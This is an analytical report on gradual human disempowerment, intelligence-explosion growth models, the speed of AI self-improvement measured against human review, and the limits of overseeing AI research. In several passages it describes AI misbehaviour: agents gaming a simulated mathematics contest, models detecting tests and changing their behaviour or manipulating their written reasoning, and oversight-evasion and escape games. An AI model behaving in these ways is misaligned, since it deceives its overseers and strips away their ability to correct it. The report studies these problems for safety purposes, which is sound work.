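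If humans hand over control to AI gradually, there is no specific point at which people can vote against it. Regular reports could create one, because a government could decide in advance that a company must stop and explain itself when, for example, AI chooses more than half of the experiments. Companies would have to count honestly, and they should not count human approval as control if it never changes a decision.

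### How drift works

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning from one company to a whole society. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI seized power or plotted against anyone.

Institutions serve people partly because of explicit controls such as votes and consumer choice, and partly because they need people to run them. *Liberty by Design* makes the same point about companies, governments and armies, which fail if enough people leave. When AI can do the work, institutions lose this second reason to treat people well. They may also pursue their existing incentives more effectively, including the ones that were never good for people.

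People influence the economy by working and spending. As AI becomes cheaper and better than human workers, companies that use it grow faster than those that don't, and less of the economy's income goes to wages. More of the spending then comes from automated companies that buy chips, energy and machines from one another, so producers respond less to what people want.

People could lose influence in this way while getting richer. Suppose human spending makes up 80% of demand and grows by 2% a year, while purchases by automated companies make up the other 20% and grow by 30%. After ten years, people are spending about 22% more, but their share of demand has fallen to about 26%. Automated companies could increasingly outbid them for scarce things such as land and electricity.

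Culture has so far needed human minds to create it, choose among its products and pass them on. This limited how harmful it could be, because a way of life that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI can now produce stories, arguments and companionship in vast quantities and test which versions hold people's attention. Eventually AI systems might both produce and consume much of culture, and ideas could then spread whether or not they were good for people.

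Some of this is already familiar. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) describes a talk that the writer had looked forward to, where the slides were full of words that Claude had obviously written. One such talk does little harm, but if speakers stop working out their own views because a model can supply some, the audience no longer learns what anybody thinks.

The state depends on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gives rulers a practical reason to keep them reasonably content. Governments funded mainly by oil need their citizens less and often listen to them less. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies, and used AI for its police and administration, would be in a similar position. Elections might continue, but officials would rely on AI to draft laws too numerous and complicated for voters or legislators to follow. Citizens would also find it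 much harder to strike or rebel.

These changes would reinforce each other. Companies with more money can buy political influence and shape what people read. People who are used to AI making decisions will object less when the government lets it make decisions too. A government that depends on revenue from AI companies will also be reluctant to regulate them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that protecting people in only one of the three areas would be enough.

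### Objections to the drift argument

If AI systems were aligned with the people who used them, everyone could have an assistant that warned them when they were losing influence and argued for their interests at least as well as a corporate lawyer. This would probably help a great deal. But an assistant might correctly tell a shopkeeper both that automation was weakening human influence and that her shop would close if she alone refused to automate. She would need an agreement with other shopkeepers, or a law. Assistants could help people negotiate either, if enough people asked them to.

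People can also use aligned assistants in ways that make drift worse. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter expected that some religious believers would tell their AI to keep them faithful for life, and that others would copy them to prove their loyalty. The members of a whole community could then lose the ability to change their minds, even though each assistant was doing what its user asked.

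Another objection is that people can have influence without working, because they can own things. Retired shareholders, for example, can still vote out a company's directors. If people owned the AI systems, they would receive the income and could decide how to spend it. But most people own few shares, and ownership is worth something only while a state enforces it. *AI 2040* tries to solve the first problem with a dividend for every citizen, which in the scenario rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. People would receive that income only as long as whoever controlled the government kept paying it.

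The most hopeful objection is that drift is slow, so people would notice and correct it. They have corrected slow harms before. Factory owners in the nineteenth century employed young children for long hours, and over several decades reformers and unions largely ended this in the industrial countries. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, which gives some reason to think there would be time for a similar correction.

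However, those workers could strike, and governments needed them as soldiers and taxpayers and feared a revolt. Drift would gradually remove this leverage, so a correction possible in its first decade might be impossible by its third. People would do better to get the protections they want while employers and governments still need their work and taxes. These protections could include a legal share in the income from AI or a rule that soldiers must be human.

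## How fast self-improvement runs compared with human decisions

People can steer an intelligence explosion only if they can notice a change, decide what to do and carry out the decision before the AI systems have advanced further. A correction that takes ten years can be quick enough for a problem that develops over thirty, but it would come too late for a process that is over in two. Since the 1980s, researchers have modelled how fast AI could improve AI, and in autumn 2026 developers and an outside evaluator published measurements of how fast it is doing so.

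### The growth equation

A common way to model self-improvement is to make the speed of progress depend on how capable AI already is:

*dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>*

Here *A* is capability, *dA/dt* is how fast it rises, and *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* measures how strongly gains in AI capability speed up further progress. Each doubling of capability then takes 2<sup>1−*r*</sup> times as long as the one before.

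Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months. If *r* is 0.5, the second takes about seventeen months and the third twenty-four, so AI keeps improving but by a smaller percentage each year. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes twelve months, which is exponential growth. If *r* is 1.5, the second doubling takes about eight and a half months and the third six. Doubling times then shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months. Mathematicians call this a singularity because capability rises toward infinity at a fixed date.

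In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord says he isn't sure anyone working in the field expects this to happen literally. Something the equation leaves out would stop the process first. But the equation could still describe a large part of the rise, and that part might be enough to take AI far beyond human ability.

Several recent models derive *r* from a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. In Jones's theory, twice as many researchers achieve less than twice as much, because they duplicate some of each other's work. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. With *L* researchers, each with productivity *δ*, the equation is

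*dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>*

A lower *λ* means more duplication, and a higher *β* means ideas get harder to find more quickly. If the number of researchers stays the same, technology cannot even grow exponentially.

As Ord explains, a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and co-authors replaces the human researchers with AI systems that do research equally well. *A* is now the AI's efficiency, so when it doubles, a developer can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The workforce *L* is computing power multiplied by *A*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*, so progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*.

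For example, if *λ* is 0.7, doubling the workforce multiplies its output by about 1.62. If *β* is 0.5, the greater difficulty of finding ideas multiplies the growth rate by about 0.71, and the two effects together make growth about 15% faster after each doubling of efficiency. If *β* is 0.9, the greater difficulty multiplies the growth rate by only 0.54, and growth becomes about 13% slower. So a fairly small error in estimating either number could turn a forecast of an explosion into a forecast of a slowdown. Ord warns that measurements of AI progress are rough and noisy, while the equations are extremely sensitive near the borderline.

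In this model, the number of AI researchers grows rapidly, but they never become more intelligent. Ord therefore treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also use their research to make themselves more intelligent. But adding researchers helps less if they all have to wait for the same chips. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the eightfold increase in code reported by Anthropic does not mean eight times as much research, because progress needs computing power as well as labour.

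Other kinds of work can also hold research back. By Amdahl's law, if coding used to take half of researchers' time, even instant coding would only double the number of projects they could finish. An eightfold increase in code would have to include a lot that nobody would have bothered to write before, which may still be useful but is probably less so on average.

### Improvement in rounds

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, but a model can't help build its successor until it exists. Ord therefore divides self-improvement into rounds and focuses on the generation time, which is the time between one AI system and the next one it helps build.

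Suppose capability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of the current level. Capability rises to 2 after the first round, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after the fifth round, more than 3.2 million. If capability grew continuously by the same rule, it would reach infinity in the time one round takes. With separate rounds of equal length, it stays finite, because only finitely many rounds can happen before any date and each adds a finite amount.

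A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the time per round has to shrink toward zero fast enough to keep the total finite. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total grows without limit, and ten years hold more than 12,000 rounds but still a finite number. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years.

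A singularity also requires the gains to add up without limit. If the first round adds 1 to capability, the second 1/2, the third 1/4 and so on, the total gain never exceeds 2. Ord proves that a process made up of rounds has a singularity if and only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains do not. Even enormous gains therefore can't produce a singularity if the rounds get shorter too slowly, while small gains can if they add up without limit and the rounds shorten fast enough.

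The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and AI takes over the research behind this. After the first doubling, the AI researchers also run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and the times keep halving, so in this model computer speed would become infinite within four years. In practice, faster chips also require factories, money and increasingly difficult discoveries, and these don't all speed up when the researchers do.

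Ord thinks it highly unlikely that people or AI could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades, while developing better pretraining methods takes months. An AI can improve its own scaffold, the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools, in seconds, but the gains would probably soon run out if the model stayed the same. In a 2025 paper on AI that speeds up its own training, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson don't suggest that it could do so indefinitely either.

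Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly pass through four phases. In the first, human researchers would produce roughly exponential growth. In the second, AI would do more of the work, shortening the time between AI generations and speeding up growth. In the third, that time could fall no further, so growth would be exponential again, but at machine speed. In the fourth, progress would level off, perhaps because the chips or the training data were no longer good enough. Human decisions would begin to fall behind in the second phase, and people would have the least time to react in the third.

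### What happens if every round needs a review

Ord mentions enforced pauses as a possible restriction on self-improvement but doesn't apply his theorem to human review. Applying it to review shows how quickly people could fall behind and how much a minimum time for each round of self-improvement would help.

Suppose the first round takes 180 days and each later round is 20% shorter. The next four rounds take about 144, 115, 92 and 74 days. The sixth begins after about 605 days and takes 59. From then on, experts who need 60 days to review each new model won't finish before its successor arrives. The tenth round begins on day 779 and takes 24 days, and the twentieth begins on day 887 and takes less than three. In the mathematical model, infinitely many rounds finish before day 900.

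The experts would therefore keep up for about 20 months, which would give them little reason to expect trouble, and then have about ten months left. Faults in the models would also spread faster, because fifty generations would take less than 900 days, and small errors in copying goals could add up to a large loss over that many generations.

Now suppose each round must take at least 60 days, the low end of the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes, because nobody can use a new model to build the next one until its review is over. The first five rounds are the same as before, but the tenth now begins on day 845 and the twentieth on day 1,445. A singularity is impossible under Ord's theorem, because at most six or seven rounds can happen in a year.

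But progress could still be very fast. If each round makes AI 1.5 times as capable, 60-day rounds make it almost 12 times as capable in a year, compared with about 2.3 times for 180-day rounds. These multiples have no exact meaning because intelligence has no natural unit, but a twelvefold gain would be a lot for people to absorb in a year. The reviewers would finish each review on time but might still understand less about each new model than about the last.

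A minimum time also doesn't limit how much AI can improve in one round. If the models became better at research, successive rounds might multiply capability by 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4. Those six rounds would make AI 315 times as capable, compared with about 11 times if each round multiplied capability by 1.5. Preventing this would require a limit on capability as well as a minimum time.

If the rule covered only new pretrained models, the developer could also get around it by training an existing model further every week or letting it rewrite its scaffold every hour. Ord's reasoning suggests, though, that these shorter loops would achieve less.

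Self-improvement could be dangerous even without a singularity. Ord warns that AI could have many of the same effects as a singularity just by making research ten times faster, even if the growth curve kept its ordinary shape. People would then see a decade of progress each year. If a government took eighteen months to pass a law, it would be responding to AI that was, at the old pace, fifteen years out of date. The disagreement over whether *r* is above or below 1 therefore matters less for human influence than it may seem, because a large but temporary speed-up could be too fast for institutions to keep up with.

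### How much AI has sped up its own development

The best outside evidence of how fast AI self-improvement is now comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, staff numbers, computing power and the use of AI.

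METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many test results. Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or its models are less specialised for benchmarks than other developers' models.

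METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the increase, though other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers told METR they saw "signs of life".

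Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of progress on algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. The company said this information could help other developers go faster, which is a legitimate concern. But the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the questions that matter most for Ord's model, such as whether further speed-ups are becoming harder.

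In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the assessment as showing no clear bottlenecks, although the analysis of bottlenecks is among the parts that Anthropic redacted. He thinks a naive extrapolation would put full RSI less than a year away. He also points out that someone who saw only Anthropic's released models could argue that there had been one jump and otherwise no change of pace, but that the scores of its internal models make this much harder to believe. The public may therefore learn about an acceleration well after it begins.

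METR's estimate doesn't show whether the rounds are getting shorter or the gains are getting larger. Suppose AI used to become 1.5 times as capable every 180 days. It would improve twice as fast if it made the same gain every 90 days, or if it became 2.25 times as capable every 180 days. In the first case, people would have half as long to study each model. In the second, they would have as long as before, but each model would differ more from the last, so what they learned about the old one would be a poorer guide to the new one. Ord wants governments to consider requiring developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. People could use those figures to tell which was happening.

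A runaway process will be difficult to recognise from test scores, even with full access. Ord gives the example of an index that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If growth kept rising by ten percentage points a month, there would never be a singularity, even though the first months look like the beginning of one. No measurement over a limited period can prove that a singularity is coming or rule it out, because that depends on what happens later.

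Some scores can even rise to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI's reliability improves from 99% to 99.9% and then to 100%, the average time between its mistakes becomes ten times longer and then infinite. Ord warns that METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete behaves somewhat like this. A system could do every task in the test perfectly and still lack abilities the test does not cover.

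### Anthropic's threshold and Google DeepMind's figures

Anthropic has tried to decide in advance how much acceleration requires a response. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the baseline pace, so that one year brings two years' worth of ordinary progress. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough unless it also doubles the pace of progress. A single model could also meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

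On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. As Zinner says, both statements can be true, because the first is about one model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

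Including expectations in a threshold makes sense because test scores show how good a model is only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them will always react late. Anthropic first told investors only that it might fail to identify an acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had already happened. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than results, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

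Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and its own greater investment.

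Less than two months later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term broadly, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. The article also links self-improvement to faster releases.

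Kavukcuoglu's remark and the October report don't necessarily conflict. In Jones's equation, progress slows if ideas become harder to find and nothing makes up for it, so AI could be doing a lot of useful research even while the index rises at the same rate as before. A company could also release models more often without improving them faster. Or the situation may have changed between October and the end of November. Google DeepMind's figures suggest that some developers may not have sped up as much as Anthropic, but METR's suggest that they may not stay slower for long.

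### How long people take

Careful outside review currently takes months. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on an assessment at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. By the second year of the example with shrinking rounds, an assessment that long would take longer than a round.

An earlier review took even longer to reach the public. Anthropic's August risk report covered the models it had on July 15. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5, sixteen weeks after July 15. By then, Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 5.5, and Mythos 5.2 followed four days later. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the researchers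 involved leaned toward thinking they had not. The delay did no obvious harm, but if the July models had been dangerous, the public would have received METR's warning after Anthropic had released a newer model.

Laws and treaties usually take much longer, though there are exceptions. The table shows how much AI progress, measured at the old pace, would happen in the time several past decisions took if it ran two or ten times as fast.

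| Decision | Time taken | Progress at twice the old pace | Progress at ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act, from the attacks of September 11, 2001 to signature | 45 days | 3 months | 15 months |
| METR's assessment at Anthropic, 2026 | 11 weeks | 5 months | 2 years |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, from the final talks to entry into force, 1963 | 87 days | 6 months | 2.4 years |
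| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force, 2021–2024 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 33 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, from signature to entry into force, 1993–1997 | 4.3 years | 8.6 years | 43 years |

At twice the old pace, a company or a regulator with the right powers can still act within one generation of models, but a legislature that starts from nothing probably can't. At ten times the old pace, even the emergency law would come more than a year late, measured in progress at the old pace. The EU has already had to revise an AI law during negotiations. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, and legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models.

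The quick decisions in the table also had unusual advantages. Almost everyone in Congress wanted to respond to the attacks, and the House of Representatives passed the Patriot Act one day after its introduction, which left members little time to read it. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the test ban in less than two weeks in July 1963, but governments had been discussing one since the 1950s. The negotiators also left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. People can act very quickly when they already know roughly what they want, but they are then likely to postpone the hardest problems.

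If AI self-improvement could run faster than people can make decisions, that is a reason to design rules in advance. After the stock market crash of 1987, American regulators and exchanges designed rules that stop trading automatically when prices fall too far. Currently, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for fifteen minutes. The rules took months to design and revise, but they now take effect without anyone having to hold a meeting. Legislators could similarly require a developer to stop using new models for AI research if the time between its model generations fell below a certain length. However, such a rule can respond only to something that people thought to measure, and a developer would have a strong incentive to define its generations so that the rule never applied.

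The default when time runs out also makes a large difference. Trading resumes after a halt unless somebody intervenes, and a 60-day waiting period would end even if the reviewers had not finished, unless a regulator extended it. A nuclear reactor that shuts down automatically, by contrast, stays off until people decide to restart it. If each round of self-improvement needed human approval to begin, the generation time would be at least as long as people took to decide, however fast the AI systems worked. The reviewers would then be under great pressure to approve each model quickly, since every extra week would be expensive for the developer. If they could no longer understand the work they were approving, they might learn nothing useful even from a slow review.

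## Whether people can still see and check the work

A reviewer who does not understand a proposal can only guess whether to reject it. Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 experiments, of which 100 are dangerous. A reviewer who rejects one in ten at random approves about 810 safe experiments and 90 dangerous ones, so the dangerous share stays at 10%. A reviewer who recognises 80% of the dangerous experiments and wrongly rejects 5% of the safe ones approves 855 safe experiments and 20 dangerous ones, which lowers the dangerous share to about 2.3%. The second reviewer rejects only slightly more proposals than the first, 125 rather than about 100, but lowers the dangerous share because they understand the proposals well enough to recognise most of the dangerous ones.

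People could stop all the research without understanding any of it. To steer it, though, they have to be able to tell which research should go ahead and which should not. Otherwise they can't foresee how their vetoes will change the outcome, however often they use them.

### Plans for a smaller human role

The journalist Kelsey Piper argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to give up much of this understanding. As AI takes over the research, people would be left to read the results of AI-run experiments, review AI-written reports, and try to confirm that the agents were still on task. Piper imagines a head of research who receives each new report before finishing the last and isn't sure whether to trust the AI that wrote it. She expects this mainly because people don't have enough attention to monitor so many agents.

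OpenAI's Pachocki writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the core challenge is to automate research in a way that keeps people involved. People are still quite involved today. By OpenAI's own figures, researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

But even people who intend to supervise AI carefully have limited time to do it. According to Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor* (2026), an analyst's blog post, about 30,000 agents were working at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Automated monitors checked the agents' actions before they were carried out, and people supervised the work. If 1,000 people did nothing but supervise these agents for eight hours a day, each agent would get an average of 16 minutes of attention per 24 hours of work.

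Code review has the same problem. Suppose Anthropic's engineers used to spend a fifth of their time reviewing code. After the eightfold increase in the company's code output, reviewing it all with the same care would take 160% of their time, so even if they did nothing else, they could review only about five eighths of it. Favaro and Clark warn, according to Coinlive, that human review could become the bottleneck in AI development. A developer facing that bottleneck can accept a slower pace, find a better way to check, or check less.

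### Measuring the oversight gap

To find out which of these is happening, outsiders would need figures that developers mostly don't publish. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen such measures. It defines oversight of AI research as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it. It distinguishes how much oversight the research needs, how much an organisation could provide, and how much it actually provides. The oversight gap is the difference between what the research needs and what it gets. A developer with fifty experts who could review every experiment has plenty of capacity, but the gap will still be large if all fifty are busy building the next model.

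Automation could make AI research easier to check, because agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them constantly, which human employees would not accept. People who no longer write code could also spend the time on review. But automation could also make checking harder, because agents produce more work and it may be more difficult to follow. A company might employ fewer researchers, and those who stay might lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work themselves.

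Chan and colleagues group their metrics by how people would collect them:

- **Experiments** would test how well AI does AI research, how it compares with people and mixed teams, and how much less computing power a given result needs each year. They would also test for misaligned behaviour and measure how often a company's safeguards catch an AI that has instructions to sabotage research.
- **Surveys** would ask staff how much AI speeds up their work and what part it plays in major decisions, such as whether to start a training run.
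- **Operational records** would show how researchers spend their time, how many faults turn up in AI-generated work, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research.
- **Organisational records** would cover the number of researchers and their performance, the uses of computing power, its share of research spending, and the actions that AI may take without approval.

No single metric is enough to tell whether people can still check the work. A count of faults includes only those that somebody found. Suppose a company's AI-generated work contains 100 faults one year and reviewers catch 80 of them. The next year it contains 200, but the reviewers are overworked and catch only 60. Reported faults have fallen by a quarter, but undetected faults have risen from 20 to 140. The company could discover this by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 30% of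 the planted faults and report 60 others, the true number of faults that weren't planted is probably around 200.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the metrics would show automation only after it had happened, and that companies might understate how much they had automated to avoid government intervention. They also warn that research could be almost entirely automated but still held back by one task that only people can do. If AI learned that task, the metrics would barely change, but progress could suddenly become much faster.

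### What the CSET workshop could not settle

Experts disagree about whether better data would reveal an intelligence explosion in time. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that people should prepare for it now. Participants also expected human oversight of AI research to decline as AI did more of the research, because researchers already struggle to fully understand what today's systems produce and competition leaves less time for review.

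The participants disagreed about what automation would lead to. It might enable further automation until people were barely involved, or it might run out of useful improvements fairly early. Tasks that AI could not do might hold it back, keeping people closely involved at a manageable pace. Or each round of automation might create new kinds of work for people, which Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie" model, so that people could remain central to the research even if it moved very fast.

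Both optimists and sceptics about rapid progress can explain away evidence against their views. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expected slow progress could say that the models lacked general intelligence, and someone who expected fast progress could say that they only needed better software. If AI automates another tenth of the research, optimists will see progress speeding up, while sceptics will say that AI has done the easy part and is about to stall.

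Toner and colleagues rank research tasks in levels, from engineering through experiments and new ideas to strategy and leadership. They knew of no tests for the top two levels, and warn that evidence of progress there may not appear until shortly before AI can do everything. METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before makes an early plateau look less likely, but it does not show whether people will still have an important part in the research two years from now.

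### Methods that work for now

People do not need to follow every step of the research if they can reliably detect bad behaviour by AI systems. They can watch what a system does, read the reasoning it writes out, examine its internal computations, and read the messages that AI agents send one another. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, interviewed 25 experts about these methods. Its paper *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concludes that the methods largely work well today but rely on features of current systems that may not last.

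The written reasoning, called the chain of thought, is currently the most informative of these. Pachocki explains that it can be trustworthy if training rewards a model only for its results and never judges the reasoning, because the model then has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. OpenAI has made this its main monitoring method, but Pachocki writes that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing their reasoning down.

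The full AISI report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. Some have already begun. For example, models increasingly detect when somebody is testing them and adjust their behaviour. Experts disagree about whether others will happen, such as developers switching to designs that reason internally instead of in text. Methods for reading a model's internal computations are promising but not yet mature enough to replace the oversight people might lose.

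Taylor and colleagues rated these dangers for the period before AI research is fully automated, so their ratings don't cover substantially superhuman systems. During that period, developers have a lot of control over how much of an AI's reasoning they can see. They can keep the reasoning free from training pressure, measure whether it is becoming less informative, and decline to use a more efficient design whose reasoning is hidden. But few developers routinely track the features that oversight depends on, so they could lose some oversight without noticing.

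### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

The harder problem is checking a system much more capable than its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* using games in which one AI model played an overseer and another tried to evade it. Depending on the game, overseers had to find a hidden opponent in a group, judge a debate, inspect code for a hidden flaw, or try to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company.

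Engels and colleagues used the results to estimate how often the overseer would succeed against a system 400 points stronger on a general scale of ability. The scale is borrowed from chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games out of eleven. The overseer's estimated success rate was 51.7% in the debate, 13.5% in the hidden-opponent game, 10.0% in code inspection and 9.4% in the simulated escape. In the debate, a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The estimated rates fell further as the gap in ability grew.

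These estimates already assume that the overseer gets help from intermediate systems when that improves its chances. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. If the overseer has a rating of *G* in the game and the evader has a rating of *H*, the overseer wins with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + 10<sup>(*H* − *G*)/400</sup>)

and the whole chain succeeds only if every check does. Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and that extra capability helps both roles equally. If the task gives overseers an 800-point advantage over equally capable evaders, one direct check succeeds half the time, but a chain of five smaller checks succeeds about 88% of the time. If the task gives overseers no advantage, one direct check succeeds about 1% of the time and the chain only about 0.2%. Small steps are therefore useful only on tasks that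 favour the overseer.

The choice of task also matters in practice. In three of the four games, greater general ability helped overseers more than it helped evaders, but in code inspection it helped evaders more. The games were also much simpler than real research, and the models were only playing roles, so the percentages are not forecasts.

Even a fairly reliable check can fail eventually if people have to repeat it often. Suppose each new generation of AI brings a 5% chance that people permanently lose control. The chance that they are still in control falls to 50% after about 13.5 generations. That takes almost seven years if a generation lasts 180 days, but about 13 months if it lasts 30 days.

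### A hundred agents and half an hour

Checking also has to lead to action in time. Frontier recounts a 2026 experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers put a hundred AI agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents noticed the cheating and complained, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a proposed fix. The rest of the contest had collapsed about half an hour after the first agent discovered the shortcut, and the researchers read the complaints afterwards.

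The experiment ran in an isolated system and the organisers could safely let it continue, so it doesn't prove that people would have been unable to stop it. AI systems also found the problem and reported it without help, which is somewhat encouraging. But nobody with the power to pause the contest was reading the reports. A developer could set the work to pause automatically after a credible complaint, until a person had looked at it. People would then have to tolerate some false alarms, including some from agents that wanted to obstruct the work.

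Groups of agents are also harder to check than single agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that many current monitoring and testing methods will not simply carry over to groups, which can have dangerous abilities that no member has alone. A developer could therefore approve each agent individually and still be surprised by what they do together.

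### When checking is easier than producing

The best reason for optimism is that people can often check an answer they could not have found themselves. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,633 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 89 times 97 equals 8,633. If much of AI research were like this, people could keep control of systems far more capable than themselves.

People can trust a mathematical proof without trusting the AI that wrote it or following its reasoning if a computer can check each step. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. Twelve referees worked on it for years and could only say they were 99% certain it was correct. By 2014, Hales and his collaborators had rewritten the proof in a formal language, in which a fairly small program can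 confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. OpenAI's models produced a checkable version of their proof of the local smoothing conjecture in a day.

People who rely on a proof still have to understand what it proves. Suppose somebody asks for a program that sorts lists, along with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The proof would be valid, but the request left out that the output must contain the same items as the input. People make such mistakes more easily when they specify something complicated, such as what it means for a system to be safe.

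Checking work can also be harder than producing it, as software shows. In 2012, the developers of OpenSSL, a program that protects much of the internet's traffic, released a version with a small error that exposed private data. Anyone could read the code, but nobody publicly reported the flaw until 2014. Showing that a program has no serious flaws is harder than showing that it works on one example, because you have to rule out every way it could go wrong.

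AI can make some of this checking easier. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several methods, including systems that criticise their own work and debates between AI systems. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to point out the page of a 500-page argument that contains a mistake, so the judge only has to decide whether the objection is right. Breaking work into steps also helps. Earlier research cited in *The Oversight Game* (2025) found that models learned mathematical reasoning significantly better from feedback on each step than from feedback on the final answer alone.

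AI monitors help less if they share weaknesses. If two monitors each miss 10% of faults independently, only 1% of faults get past both. If the second monitor misses half of the faults that the first one misses, perhaps because a developer trained them on similar data, 5% get past both. People can partly protect themselves by checking a random sample of results. If experts carefully examine 300 of 10,000 results and find no faults, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are faulty. But if only one of the 10,000 results contains a disastrous fault, there is only a 3% chance that it is in the sample.

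How far people can rely on any of this depends on what the AI claims to have done.

| What an AI researcher might claim | How people could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem is true | Run a proof checker | Whether the formal statement means what people think it does |
| A new method makes training 10% cheaper | Train models with and without it | Whether the method also changes how the model behaves |
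| A program has no serious flaws | Test it, review it and prove some of its properties | Whether it has flaws that nobody thought to look for |
| A research direction is the most promising one | Pursue it and some alternatives | What the directions nobody tried would have produced |
| A model would stay honest if it had real power | Test it and study its internal workings | Whether it would behave differently once the power was real |

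The claims near the bottom matter most for steering, and only they lack a clear test. Chan and colleagues similarly say that reasonable people can disagree about what counts as a fault in a research paper, and that a fault may be found only long after publication. According to Pachocki, current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others. This may widen the gap that Kapoor and colleagues see between checkable and open-ended work.

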